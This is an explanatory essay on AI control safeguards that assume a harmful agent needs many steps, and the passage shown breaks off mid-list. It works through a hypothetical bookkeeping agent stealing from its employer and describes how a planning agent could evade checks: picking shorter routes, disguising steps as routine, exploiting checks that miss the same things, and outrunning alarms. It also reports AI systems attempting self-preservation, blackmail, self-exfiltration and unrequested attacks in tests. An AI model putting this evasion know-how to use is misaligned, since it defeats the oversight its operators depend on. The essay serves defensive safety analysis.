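# AI control safeguards that depend on an attack taking many steps

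## What it means to count on an attack taking many steps

Some safeguards around AI agents assume that an agent would need to take many actions to do serious harm. Each action would give a person or software a chance to notice the attack, and one alarm in time would stop it. If this is right, no single safeguard has to be very good, because the agent has to get past it repeatedly. Network defenders have used a version of this argument since 2011, and they took the idea from military planning. The argument is harder to rely on with AI agents, because an agent may plan the whole series of actions before it starts and choose ones that look like routine work.

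### Agents, control and the assumed adversary

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little to no human oversight. Its examples are creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same definition and adds an entry for "autonomous planning", the ability to develop and carry out multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance. Employers want this ability, but an agent that can plan a month-end close across a company's accounts probably has much of what it would need to plan a theft from those accounts.

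AI control is the set of measures meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, describes two challenges in *Our priority research areas*: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place. AI control addresses the first challenge. The main alternative, which addresses the second, is usually called alignment.

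In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues also use the word "control" more broadly, to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, which would include correcting honest mistakes. They separately treat the case of very capable systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. The two cases call for different engineering. An agent that wanted to avoid notice would be an adversary because it would choose its actions partly by where the sensors are, unlike a gust of wind that pushes an aircraft off course.

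Control safeguards treat the AI as a possible adversary. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable AI systems will act in line with human intentions, and that safeguards against misuse by people are not meant to resist deliberate subversion by the AI itself. Testing an agent before deployment does not rule out such subversion, because models can now often detect that they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report makes the results less trustworthy. They also report that in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, researchers have observed AI systems attempting self-preservation, blackmail and "self-exfiltration" (copying themselves out of their developer's control).

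None of this shows that any particular agent wants to steal. Designers assume the worst because a safeguard has to work even when trusting the agent was a mistake, much as a bank requires two people to open the vault in case one of them is dishonest. AISI describes tests of whether a safeguard meets that standard, in which a red team, people who play the attacker, uses stand-in AI models and simulated workplaces to see what would happen if a misaligned model were at work.

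### Steps, checks and routes

Take a company that hands its supplier payments to a bookkeeping agent. If the agent wanted to steal, it would have to do five things:

1. register a false supplier;
2. get the supplier approved;
3. submit an invoice in the supplier's name;
4. release the payment;
5. adjust the ledger so that the books balance.

Each of these is a step, meaning one action that an attack needs before it can continue. A route is the complete series of steps, ending in the harm. Several routes may lead to the same harm, and the company cannot choose which one the agent takes.

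A check is anything that can block or report a step, such as a ceiling on payments, a human reviewer, or a monitor. A monitor reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm when they look suspicious. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe the main kinds of check and a limit of each. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, are effective at spotting flawed reasoning but can be unreliable. Monitors of a model's internal computations lack robustness. Human reviewers are slower than software and tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. A designer who has only checks like these has an obvious interest in an argument that weak checks give more protection when combined.

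The most important adversary for that argument is a planner, which chooses all its steps in advance, knowing or guessing where the checks are. An impulsive thief might register the false supplier before working out how to get the payment out, but a planner would not register it until it had a way to do that.

Suppose that each of the five steps meets one check, that each check catches its step with probability 0.3, and that the checks work independently. The 0.3 is for illustration; nobody has measured it. The agent gets past one check with probability 0.7 and past all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. In general, if a route has n steps and a check catches each with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. If the chances differ from step to step, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each check. Adding steps lowers the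 chance of success, and at p = 0.3, thirteen steps are enough to bring it below 1%.

| Chance of catching each step (p) | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

Layered checks are several checks used together, and their placement matters. The safety report calls layering defence-in-depth: multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Those layers all apply to a single exchange with the model. In the bookkeeping office, the equivalent would be to put a payment ceiling, a monitor and a human approver on the release of the payment. The agent would then need one payment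 that passes all three checks, and a change that helps it pass one may make another harder to pass. For instance, splitting a payment to stay under the ceiling gives the approver several odd payments to look at.

When each of the five steps has one check, the agent can deal with the checks one at a time. While it registers the supplier, it only has to satisfy whoever examines new suppliers, and it can turn to the invoice afterwards. It can also wait between steps, or give up halfway having done little that anyone would call theft. But spreading the theft over five steps also gives the company time, a growing record, and a chance to stop it long before any money moves. The formula misses this difference, because it gives 17% both for five independent checks on one payment and for one check on each of five steps.

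### Where the argument comes from

The claim that catching one step is enough to stop an attack goes back to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011). The three worked at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-resourced groups that break into networks over years to take sensitive information. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US targeting doctrine, where it means the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Cybersecurity first principles* (Howard, 2020) traces that sequence to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi soldiers could fire mobile Scud missiles long before American pilots found them. General John Jumper afterwards told the US Air Force to cut the process from hours or days to under ten minutes.

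In the military version the chain is one's own procedure, and the aim is to get through it fast. Hutchins and colleagues turned this around. They treated the intruder's procedure as the chain and looked for places to cut it. Their intrusion kill chain has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, in which the intruder researches and selects targets;
2. weaponization, which packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document;
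3. delivery, often by email;
4. exploitation, when the code runs on the victim's machine;
5. installation of a backdoor that keeps the way in open;
6. command and control, a channel from the victim's machine to the intruder's server;
7. actions on objectives, typically the theft of data.

The intruder can do what it came for only after completing the first six stages. For each stage, they listed what a defender could do to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the intruder. Patching software, for example, denies exploitation, and an audit log helps to detect the last stage, actions on objectives. They concluded from the chain's structure that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They also concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. The idea caught on quickly. MITRE (2012), an American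 non-profit research organisation, repeated that understanding an adversary's kill chain gives defenders more opportunity to discover and respond to an attack.

Howard thinks the kill chain improved on the general layering of defences that came before it. Defenders used to install overlapping controls and hope that intruders would run into them. The kill chain let them put controls where the intruder has to pass, like a platoon that knows where the enemy will cross the river. The comparison works as long as the enemy does not know who is waiting at the crossing, but a planner, by definition, knows or has a good guess.

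The "just one mitigation" claim is that an intrusion fails if a defender stops any stage. It doesn't establish how likely a defender is to stop one, and for that Hutchins and colleagues relied on repetition. They argued that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, so a defender can learn something from each attempt about the next. Their case study is three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two, on 3 and 4 March, used the same flaw in Adobe's PDF software. The third, on 23 March, used a flaw in PowerPoint that neither the vendor nor the defenders knew about. The defenders still stopped it, because the sender had connected from the same network address as in the second attempt and the backdoor was identical to the earlier ones. This is good evidence about intruders who keep coming back, though it covers only one adversary at one company. It has little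 bearing on a single attack by an adversary that took care to repeat nothing. Hutchins and colleagues also acknowledged that an analyst who catches an intrusion at one stage can assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded.

Applying the argument to AI agents takes some care, because an agent at work is an insider. Microsoft's *What is the cyber kill chain?* lists insiders among the kill chain model's known weaknesses, since they already have access to some systems. The bookkeeping agent has a login and free access to the payment system from its first day. Its employer has in effect completed the first six stages for it, and all five steps of the theft fall inside the seventh. The seven stages therefore cannot be used as a count of the steps an agent needs, and someone has to count those steps separately for each job and each set of permissions.

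The number of steps also depends on what the attacker knows. Rutherford and White, in *Cyber Kill Chain Model Needs A Makeover*, object that real intruders do not go through the stages in order. Once inside, they gather information and return to earlier stages. In the 2012 theft of financial records from South Carolina's Department of Revenue, the intruders compromised 44 systems and used at least 33 different pieces of malicious software and utilities over six weeks. Rutherford and White read this as a sign that the intruders did not know where the data was, and argue that they would otherwise have compromised fewer systems. Some steps in a long attack serve only to gather information, and an attacker that already had it could skip them.

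### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument for relying on many steps has four premises.

1. The harm needs many steps.
2. Each step has a fair chance of drawing notice.
3. The checks do not all miss the same things.
4. An alarm comes early enough, and someone acts on it.

In the formula, premise 1 supplies n and premise 2 supplies p. Premise 3 allows the multiplication, and premise 4 allows a catch to count as a failed attack. A planner can try to undermine any of these premises.

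To get around premise 1, the AI can look for a shorter route. Microsoft notes that many cyberattacks skip stages of the kill chain or combine several into a single action. AISI has asked for research on "concentrated failures", in which relatively few actions are enough for humans to lose control of AI models that are deliberately trying to subvert that control. If the bookkeeping agent could misuse an existing supplier, it could skip the registration and approval steps. Three steps would remain, and at p = 0.3 its chance of success would double to 34%.

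Premise 2 fails if the planner keeps all five steps but makes each look like honest work, for example with an invoice that resembles the two hundred others that month. If the chance of being caught at each step fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the theft would succeed 59% of the time.

The planner would try to defeat premise 3 by looking for a kind of action that several checks miss for the same reason. Getting past one check would then make the agent more likely to get past the next, so 0.7^5 would no longer be the right calculation.

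Premise 4 can fail if the alarm comes too late. In the example, the first alarm comes at the supplier's registration in 30% of attempts, at the approval in 21%, at the invoice in about 15%, at the payment in about 10% and at the ledger in about 7%. The money has already gone by the time of the ledger alarm, so if the company cannot recall it, the theft succeeds 24% of the time instead of 17%. A planner can widen this gap by putting the steps most likely to be noticed after the harm, or by moving faster than anyone responds. Even an early alarm won't stop the attack if nobody reads it.

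These moves can reinforce one another. Three steps at p = 0.1 would give the thief a 73% chance of succeeding. They can also conflict, since a route with fewer steps may need a more conspicuous step, such as a single large transfer instead of several small pieces of routine paperwork.

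## Whether the attack needs many steps, and what they cost a planner

A long series of required steps is a strong barrier against anything that searches without foresight. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 codes, so a thief who tries them in order needs up to 10,000 attempts. But if the lock clicks whenever a wheel reaches its correct digit, the thief can find the digits one wheel at a time and open the lock in at most 40 attempts. For a lock with n wheels, the maximum is 10^n attempts without clicks and 10n with them.

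A thief guessing the combination of a silent lock, which gives no sign when only some of the digits are right, is making a blind search. Such a search tries things without foresight and keeps only what helps immediately. Getting three digits right has no visible effect, so the thief can't tell that they are worth keeping. Someone who has watched the owner open the lock needs only one attempt, however many wheels it has. A planner is in much the same position, so the number of steps protects far less against a planner than against a blind search.

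### HIV and combination therapy

Treating HIV with several drugs at once sets up a barrier of this kind. The virus makes frequent errors when it copies its genome. According to *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, it makes about 3 × 10^-5 errors per base (one letter of the genome) each time it infects a cell, and it infects about 10^8 cells a day in a chronically infected patient. That gives about 3,000 copies a day with an error at any given base. If one such change is enough to resist a drug, resistant copies will probably exist before the patient takes the first dose.

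If resistance takes changes at three given bases in the same copy, the calculation becomes (3 × 10^-5)^3 × 10^8, or 0.0000027 copies a day.

| Changes needed in one copy | Expected copies per day | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 29 seconds |
| 2 | 0.09 | 11 days |
| 3 | 0.0000027 | about 1,000 years |

Other estimates give a similar result. *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance* gives figures of up to 10^10 new viruses a day and an error rate of about 1 × 10^-5. At those rates, 100,000 copies a day would have one given change, and a copy with all three would appear about every 270 years. Both calculations overestimate how often helpful changes occur, because they count any error at the right base when only a particular one would help.

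Doctors at first treated HIV without this barrier. *Running Loose or Getting Lost* reports that azidothymidine (AZT), which came into use in 1987, did not improve long-term outcomes on its own because resistant strains took over. When patients take lamivudine alone, resistant strains appear within a few weeks, according to *Computational Study to Determine When to Initiate and Alternate Therapy*. Since the second half of the 1990s, doctors have usually combined three drugs, chosen so that a mutation against one gives no resistance to the other two, as *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* explains. Otherwise, a single mutation could defeat the whole combination.

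The barrier fails when the virus can collect the changes separately. If a doctor gives the drugs one after another, the virus needs only one change to resist the first drug. Copies with that change multiply, and the virus again needs only one change to resist the next drug, as with the clicking lock. Something similar can happen if the drugs don't reach all tissues equally well, because a virus with one change already has an advantage in a tissue that only one of the three drugs reaches. HIV can also recombine, splicing together two genomes from the same virus particle, so changes that arose in different copies can end up in one. According to *Comparison of Classifier Fusion Methods for Predicting Response to Anti HIV-1 Therapy*, mutants that resist every drug in a combination are unlikely to exist before treatment, yet treatment eventually failed in most patients. The thousand-year figure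 depends on all three drugs acting on every virus all the time, which actual treatment doesn't always achieve.

The virus has to cross what biologists call a fitness valley. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* uses the term for a harmful intermediate stage that a population must pass through to reach an advantageous one. A virus with only one of the three changes is in the valley, because the other two drugs still suppress it. A population can cross the valley if a few of these intermediates survive long enough for one to pick up the next change, which biologists call stochastic tunnelling.

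How often that happens depends on how poorly the intermediates reproduce. If each leaves 0.9 offspring on average, its line will total an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 members before it dies out, which gives ten chances for the next change instead of one. Two such intermediates in a row would cut the wait for three changes from about a thousand years to about ten.

The number of trials also matters, but not in a simple way. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled populations that could either take an immediately useful mutation or cross a fitness valley to reach something better. The chance of crossing did not simply rise or fall with population size. For a defender facing blind search, making the intermediate stages unrewarding probably works better than guessing how much searching the attacker can do.

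### What foresight changes

A planner needs no reward at the intermediate stages. When the bookkeeping agent registers a false supplier, it gains nothing, and it would gain nothing from the supplier's approval either. A blind search would have no reason to keep these steps. An agent that picked at random among a hundred possible actions at each of five points would hit on the right series once in ten billion attempts. A planner registers the supplier because it already has the invoice in mind. (Training that rewarded the steps separately would also remove the barrier, even for a system that never planned anything.)

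The success of combination therapy is therefore poor evidence that these safeguards work against a planner. At each step, though, the planner may still fail because the step is difficult, or someone may notice the attempt. The arithmetic looks the same for both risks. If a route has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the route with probability 0.9^32, about 3%. At 99% per step the figure is 72%, and at 99.9% it is 97%.

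The resemblance is misleading because skill depends on the attacker, while the chance of detection depends partly on checks the company can improve. A better model raises the 90% to 99% even if the safeguards stay the same, so a company that relied on the 3% would lose most of its protection by upgrading its own software.

Failure and detection also have different consequences, because an agent can usually try again after an unnoticed failure but may not get another attempt once it is caught. If each attempt at a step works 90% of the time, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 99%. Difficulty therefore protects best when failed attempts are visible. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, and that a check has a 10% chance of detecting each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught gets through the step undetected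 with probability 0.45/(1 − 0.45), about 82%, and through five such steps 37% of the time. A more capable agent that always succeeded at the first attempt would get through all five 59% of the time, because it would make fewer attempts that the check could detect.

### AISI's simulated attacks

The most direct measurements of whether models can complete many-step attacks come from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts an attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to the takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while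 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures. A newer version of the same model finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in the first results, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered.

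If every step were equally hard, 3 successes in 10 attempts would correspond to a reliability of 96.3% per step, and 6 in 10 to 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate. The steps were probably not equally hard. A constant 96.3% predicts an average of about 18 completed steps, but the model averaged 22, which suggests that a few difficult steps late in the series stopped it. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%.

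These tests measure difficulty without detection. AISI notes that the range had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. A failed attempt only used up some of the model's budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results kept improving up to that limit. In terms of the four premises, the tests show that n = 32 is no longer a reliable obstacle by itself, but they don't measure p.

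By December 2026 AISI had a harder test. Its "Zero Energy" range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The goal was administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI had not planted a route to it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI said "it was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI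 models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

The result has major limitations, many of which AISI reported itself. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to incidents. One important Windows protection was also off for technical reasons. The simulated network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to work to reach, though they still had no login credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

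The lack of a planted route in "Zero Energy" is the detail most relevant to the first premise. The builders of "The Last Ones" could count its steps because they had arranged them. Nobody could have given n for "Zero Energy" beforehand, since the models had to find their own route. A company's real network has no planted route either. Its security staff can count the steps on the routes they have thought of, but the shortest route may not be among them.

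### Skill without stealth

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measured both attack success and evasion, the ability to avoid detection, in two OpenAI models, using separate sets of challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from 85% to 100%. On evasion, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%.

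So the newer model was better at carrying out attacks but hardly any better at hiding them. This is encouraging for safeguards that rely on detection, but it is one comparison between two models, and evasion could improve later, for example if developers trained for it. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardened range. Both findings can be right, because Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently and nobody was responding to attacks on AISI's range.

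In the tests on AISI's ranges, the models were following instructions to attack. In September 2026 AISI published results on attacks it had not asked for. It gave models a security test with a defined scope, inside a simulation, and watched whether they went beyond it. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attack included creating fake identities, a step that is useful only for later steps, and nobody had laid out the sequence for the model.

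A model had to both start and finish an attack to count in that percentage, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect greater willingness, greater skill or both. OpenAI's classifiers, which normally block such activity, were off. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which an adversary trying to avoid notice would be unlikely to do, and it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The finding is better evidence that models can combine the steps unprompted than that they would do so in secret.

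### How long difficulty lasts

Researchers use time horizons to track how quickly models are becoming able to do harder tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. METR, a research non-profit, estimates these horizons for software engineering, and AISI does the same for narrow cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting a single weakness.

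A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1.5% of it. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. The high-percentage horizons are the relevant ones for an attacker that gets only one attempt, but the 50% horizon may be enough if the attacker can retry unnoticed.

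In November 2025, AISI estimated that its 50% and 80% cyber horizons were both doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed that trend. AISI also calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

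Under the same assumption of a constant failure rate, the chance of success at a fixed task rises to its square root each time the horizon doubles. A model that completes a 32-step route 3% of the time would complete it 19% of the time after one doubling, 43% after two and 66% after three. At 4.7 months per doubling, three doublings take about fourteen months, so a company that reviews its safeguards every two years could miss the whole change.

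AISI describes its fitted curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction, so fourteen months should not be treated as a forecast. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure the strongest models well. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results understate what the models can do.

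### The planner chooses the route

Even a correct count of the steps on one route is of little use if the planner can take another. Security engineers represent the possible routes as paths through an attack graph. Each point in the graph is something the attacker has gained, such as a login on a particular machine, and each arrow is an action that leads from one point to another.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed a security measure based on such maps, called k-zero-day safety. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about, like the PowerPoint flaw in the third attempt on Lockheed Martin. The measure, k, is the number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a given target. Counting flaws this way avoids having to estimate how likely any particular one is. Many people had considered the risk from such flaws unmeasurable, because software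 flaws are less predictable than hardware faults. A larger k means more security, because an attacker is less likely to have several unknown flaws available at once that all apply to the same network. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) presents the measure as a way for security staff to compare one arrangement of defences directly with another.

Because k counts only different flaws, if ten machines on a route run the same software, one flaw may open all ten, and the ten steps add only 1 to k. The measure therefore usefully corrects a simple count of steps, but it is hard to apply. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, point out that computing the exact value of k is impractical for large networks and that the method assumes a complete attack graph. "Zero Energy" suggests how strong that assumption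 is.

k is also a measure of difficulty. It treats unknown flaws as scarce, and AISI found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. If such flaws become cheap to find, a network with k = 3 will be less safe than it used to be even though its k has not changed.

A planner can use the same map to find the route least likely to be detected. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting through a route is still the product of (1 − p) over its steps, where p is the chance that a step is caught. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the planner can give each arrow a length of −ln(1 − p) and find the shortest path. It can do this quickly even on a large map if it has a fair idea of the probabilities.

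Suppose the agent in the bookkeeping office has a second way to steal. It changes an existing supplier's bank details and then releases a payment that the company owes. Both steps are more conspicuous than any in the five-step theft, and the checks catch each with probability 0.4. The two-step route is still shorter, with a length of 1.02 compared with 1.78 for the five-step route. The agent takes the two-step route because it succeeds 0.6^2 = 36% of the time, compared with 17% for the other.

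Now let the company add three independent checks, each of which catches the theft with probability 0.3.

| Where the company adds three checks | Five-step route | Two-step route | Planner's best chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 17% | 36% | 36% |
| On registering suppliers | 6% | 36% | 36% |
| On releasing payments | 6% | 12% | 12% |

The checks on registration cut the success of the five-step theft by about two-thirds but don't affect the theft the agent would choose. Even with thirty checks, the figure in the last column would still be 36%. A company that tested its safeguards only by acting out the five-step theft would see a clear improvement.

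The planner may be less well informed than this example assumes. If the agent misjudged the checks and took the long route a quarter of the time, it would succeed in 31% of attempts overall, and the extra checks on registration would reduce that to 28%. Keeping the checks secret therefore gives some value to checks that a well-informed planner would avoid, though the value is small in this example.

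### Steps that every route shares

Checks on payments work much better because both routes include payments. A planner cannot avoid a step that lies on every route to a harm. Someone with a limited number of checks to place would probably use their time better by finding shared steps than by lengthening a route that is already long.

Most network intrusions use one of several known steps, but these steps come at the beginning. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports, citing the NCSC's annual report, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote service. Most ordinary intruders would encounter checks placed on these four routes. But the figure describes what intruders have chosen so far, and an intruder who found all four well guarded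 would look harder for another way in.

An AI agent employed inside the organisation doesn't need any of the steps for gaining access, since it already has a login. AISI's ranges start at a similar point. In a comparison of models, AISI describes them as chains of attack that "begin at the point of initial network access", and the setup error in "Zero Energy" moved the start further in. AISI plans to test its next version from a position outside the network and from one inside. Only the inside position is relevant to an agent at work, and starting there considerably raises its chance of success. If its employer's permissions cover the first ten steps of a 32-step route, an agent that gets each remaining step right 90% of the time succeeds 10% of the time instead of 3%. At 99% per step, it succeeds 80% of the time instead of 72%.

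If the bookkeeping agent's permissions cover suppliers, invoices, payments and the ledger, it doesn't need an unknown flaw to carry out the theft, so k is zero. The difficulty of the steps offers almost no protection either, because the company chose the agent for its ability to do these things reliably, so the company has to rely on someone noticing the theft.

For an insider, the shared steps that still matter are those close to the harm, such as releasing money or sending data outside the organization. Checks there leave less time to respond, but the agent has to pass them whichever route it takes, provided the map is right. If payroll or customer refunds go through another system, a check on supplier payments covers only some of the ways money can leave.

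A company can also create a shared step by withholding a permission from the agent. If the agent prepares payments but only a person can release them, both thefts have to get past that person. If the person catches each theft with probability 0.4, independently of the other checks, the two-step theft would succeed 22% of the time and the five-step theft 10%. However, someone would have to review every honest payment too, and the 0.4 depends on the person being able to recognize a fraudulent invoice made to look like two hundred others.

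## Whether a disguised step can be seen

The bookkeeping agent can already do everything the theft requires, so the company depends on someone noticing it. The chance of catching a step, p, was fixed in the examples so far, but in practice it depends partly on how many false alarms the company will tolerate. The company could raise p to 100% by having the check report every action, but then every honest action would set off a false alarm. p also depends on how much a harmful step differs from an honest one, and the planner controls much of that difference.

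### Why most alarms are false

A check's detection rate is the share of harmful activity it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity it flags. A reviewer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, which depends on both rates and on how common attacks are.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

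Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detection system that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. If the system with the 1 in 100,000 rate caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

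The bookkeeping office has the same problem. Suppose the agent takes 250,000 actions a year and attempts the five-step theft once. If the checks flag each step with probability 0.3 and nobody interrupts the theft, they produce 1.5 true alarms on average.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2,500 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 250 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 25 | 6% |
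| 0.001% | 2.5 | 38% |

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will put up with. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, none of the four rates in the table is good enough. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly points out that even with a good detection system, a user who sets off a signal may still be more likely to be honest than a hacker. Ignoring every signal would make the system useless, so the paper proposes policies that use waiting times to decide when to respond.

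### Judging each step alone

Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and the scores are independent of one another. Scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The planner disguises its harmful steps well enough that their scores average 0.5, on a bell curve with the same spread.

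If the monitor flags every action that scores above 3, it flags one honest action in 740. It catches a disguised step only 0.6% of the time, so the five-step theft would go unnoticed 97% of the time. To catch 30% of disguised steps (p = 0.3), the company would have to lower the threshold to about 1, and the monitor would then flag 15% of honest actions. If the steps were undisguised and averaged a score of 3, a threshold of 3.5 would catch 30% of them while flagging only 0.02% of honest actions.

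A longer attack gives the monitor more chances to catch a disguised step. With the threshold of 3, it catches at least one of 20 disguised steps about 12% of the time, and 2.7% of the time it raises a false alarm over 20 honest actions. A 12% chance of detection is still weak protection when all 20 steps are harmful.

American banking law sets a threshold on single steps by requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers respond by splitting their deposits. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to do this in order to avoid the report. *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged*, published by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes a man who made transactions of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 over several weeks at different branches. FinCEN also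 reports a case in which a customer handed over two stacks of $10,000 each, then took $100 back from each when the teller began to fill in a report.

Both men were convicted, but the $10,000 threshold alone would not have caught either of them. In the first case, the evidence was a pattern across transactions. An honest customer has no particular reason to keep deposits just below $10,000, so deposits that stay under a known threshold can look suspicious when someone reviews them together. A planner that expected such a review would vary the amounts more.

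The pattern is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Prosecutors in the first case did not claim that the money came from crime, so the deposits showed only an effort to avoid reports. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* explains that under *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew the splitting itself was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

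### Adding up the evidence

The monitor can add the scores together instead of waiting for one high score. Twenty disguised steps add 10 to the total on average. Random variation partly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A threshold of 8.6 gives the same 2.7% chance of a false alarm as before. With that threshold, the monitor catches the attack about 62% of the time, compared with 12% when it judges each step alone.

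This test has to wait for all 20 steps. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed one that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. As Wald (1945) explains in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator chooses how much risk of each kind of wrong decision to accept. Suppose that the company accepts a 1% risk of accusing an honest agent and a 10% risk of clearing a harmful one. The test then works like this:

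1. Start a running total at zero.
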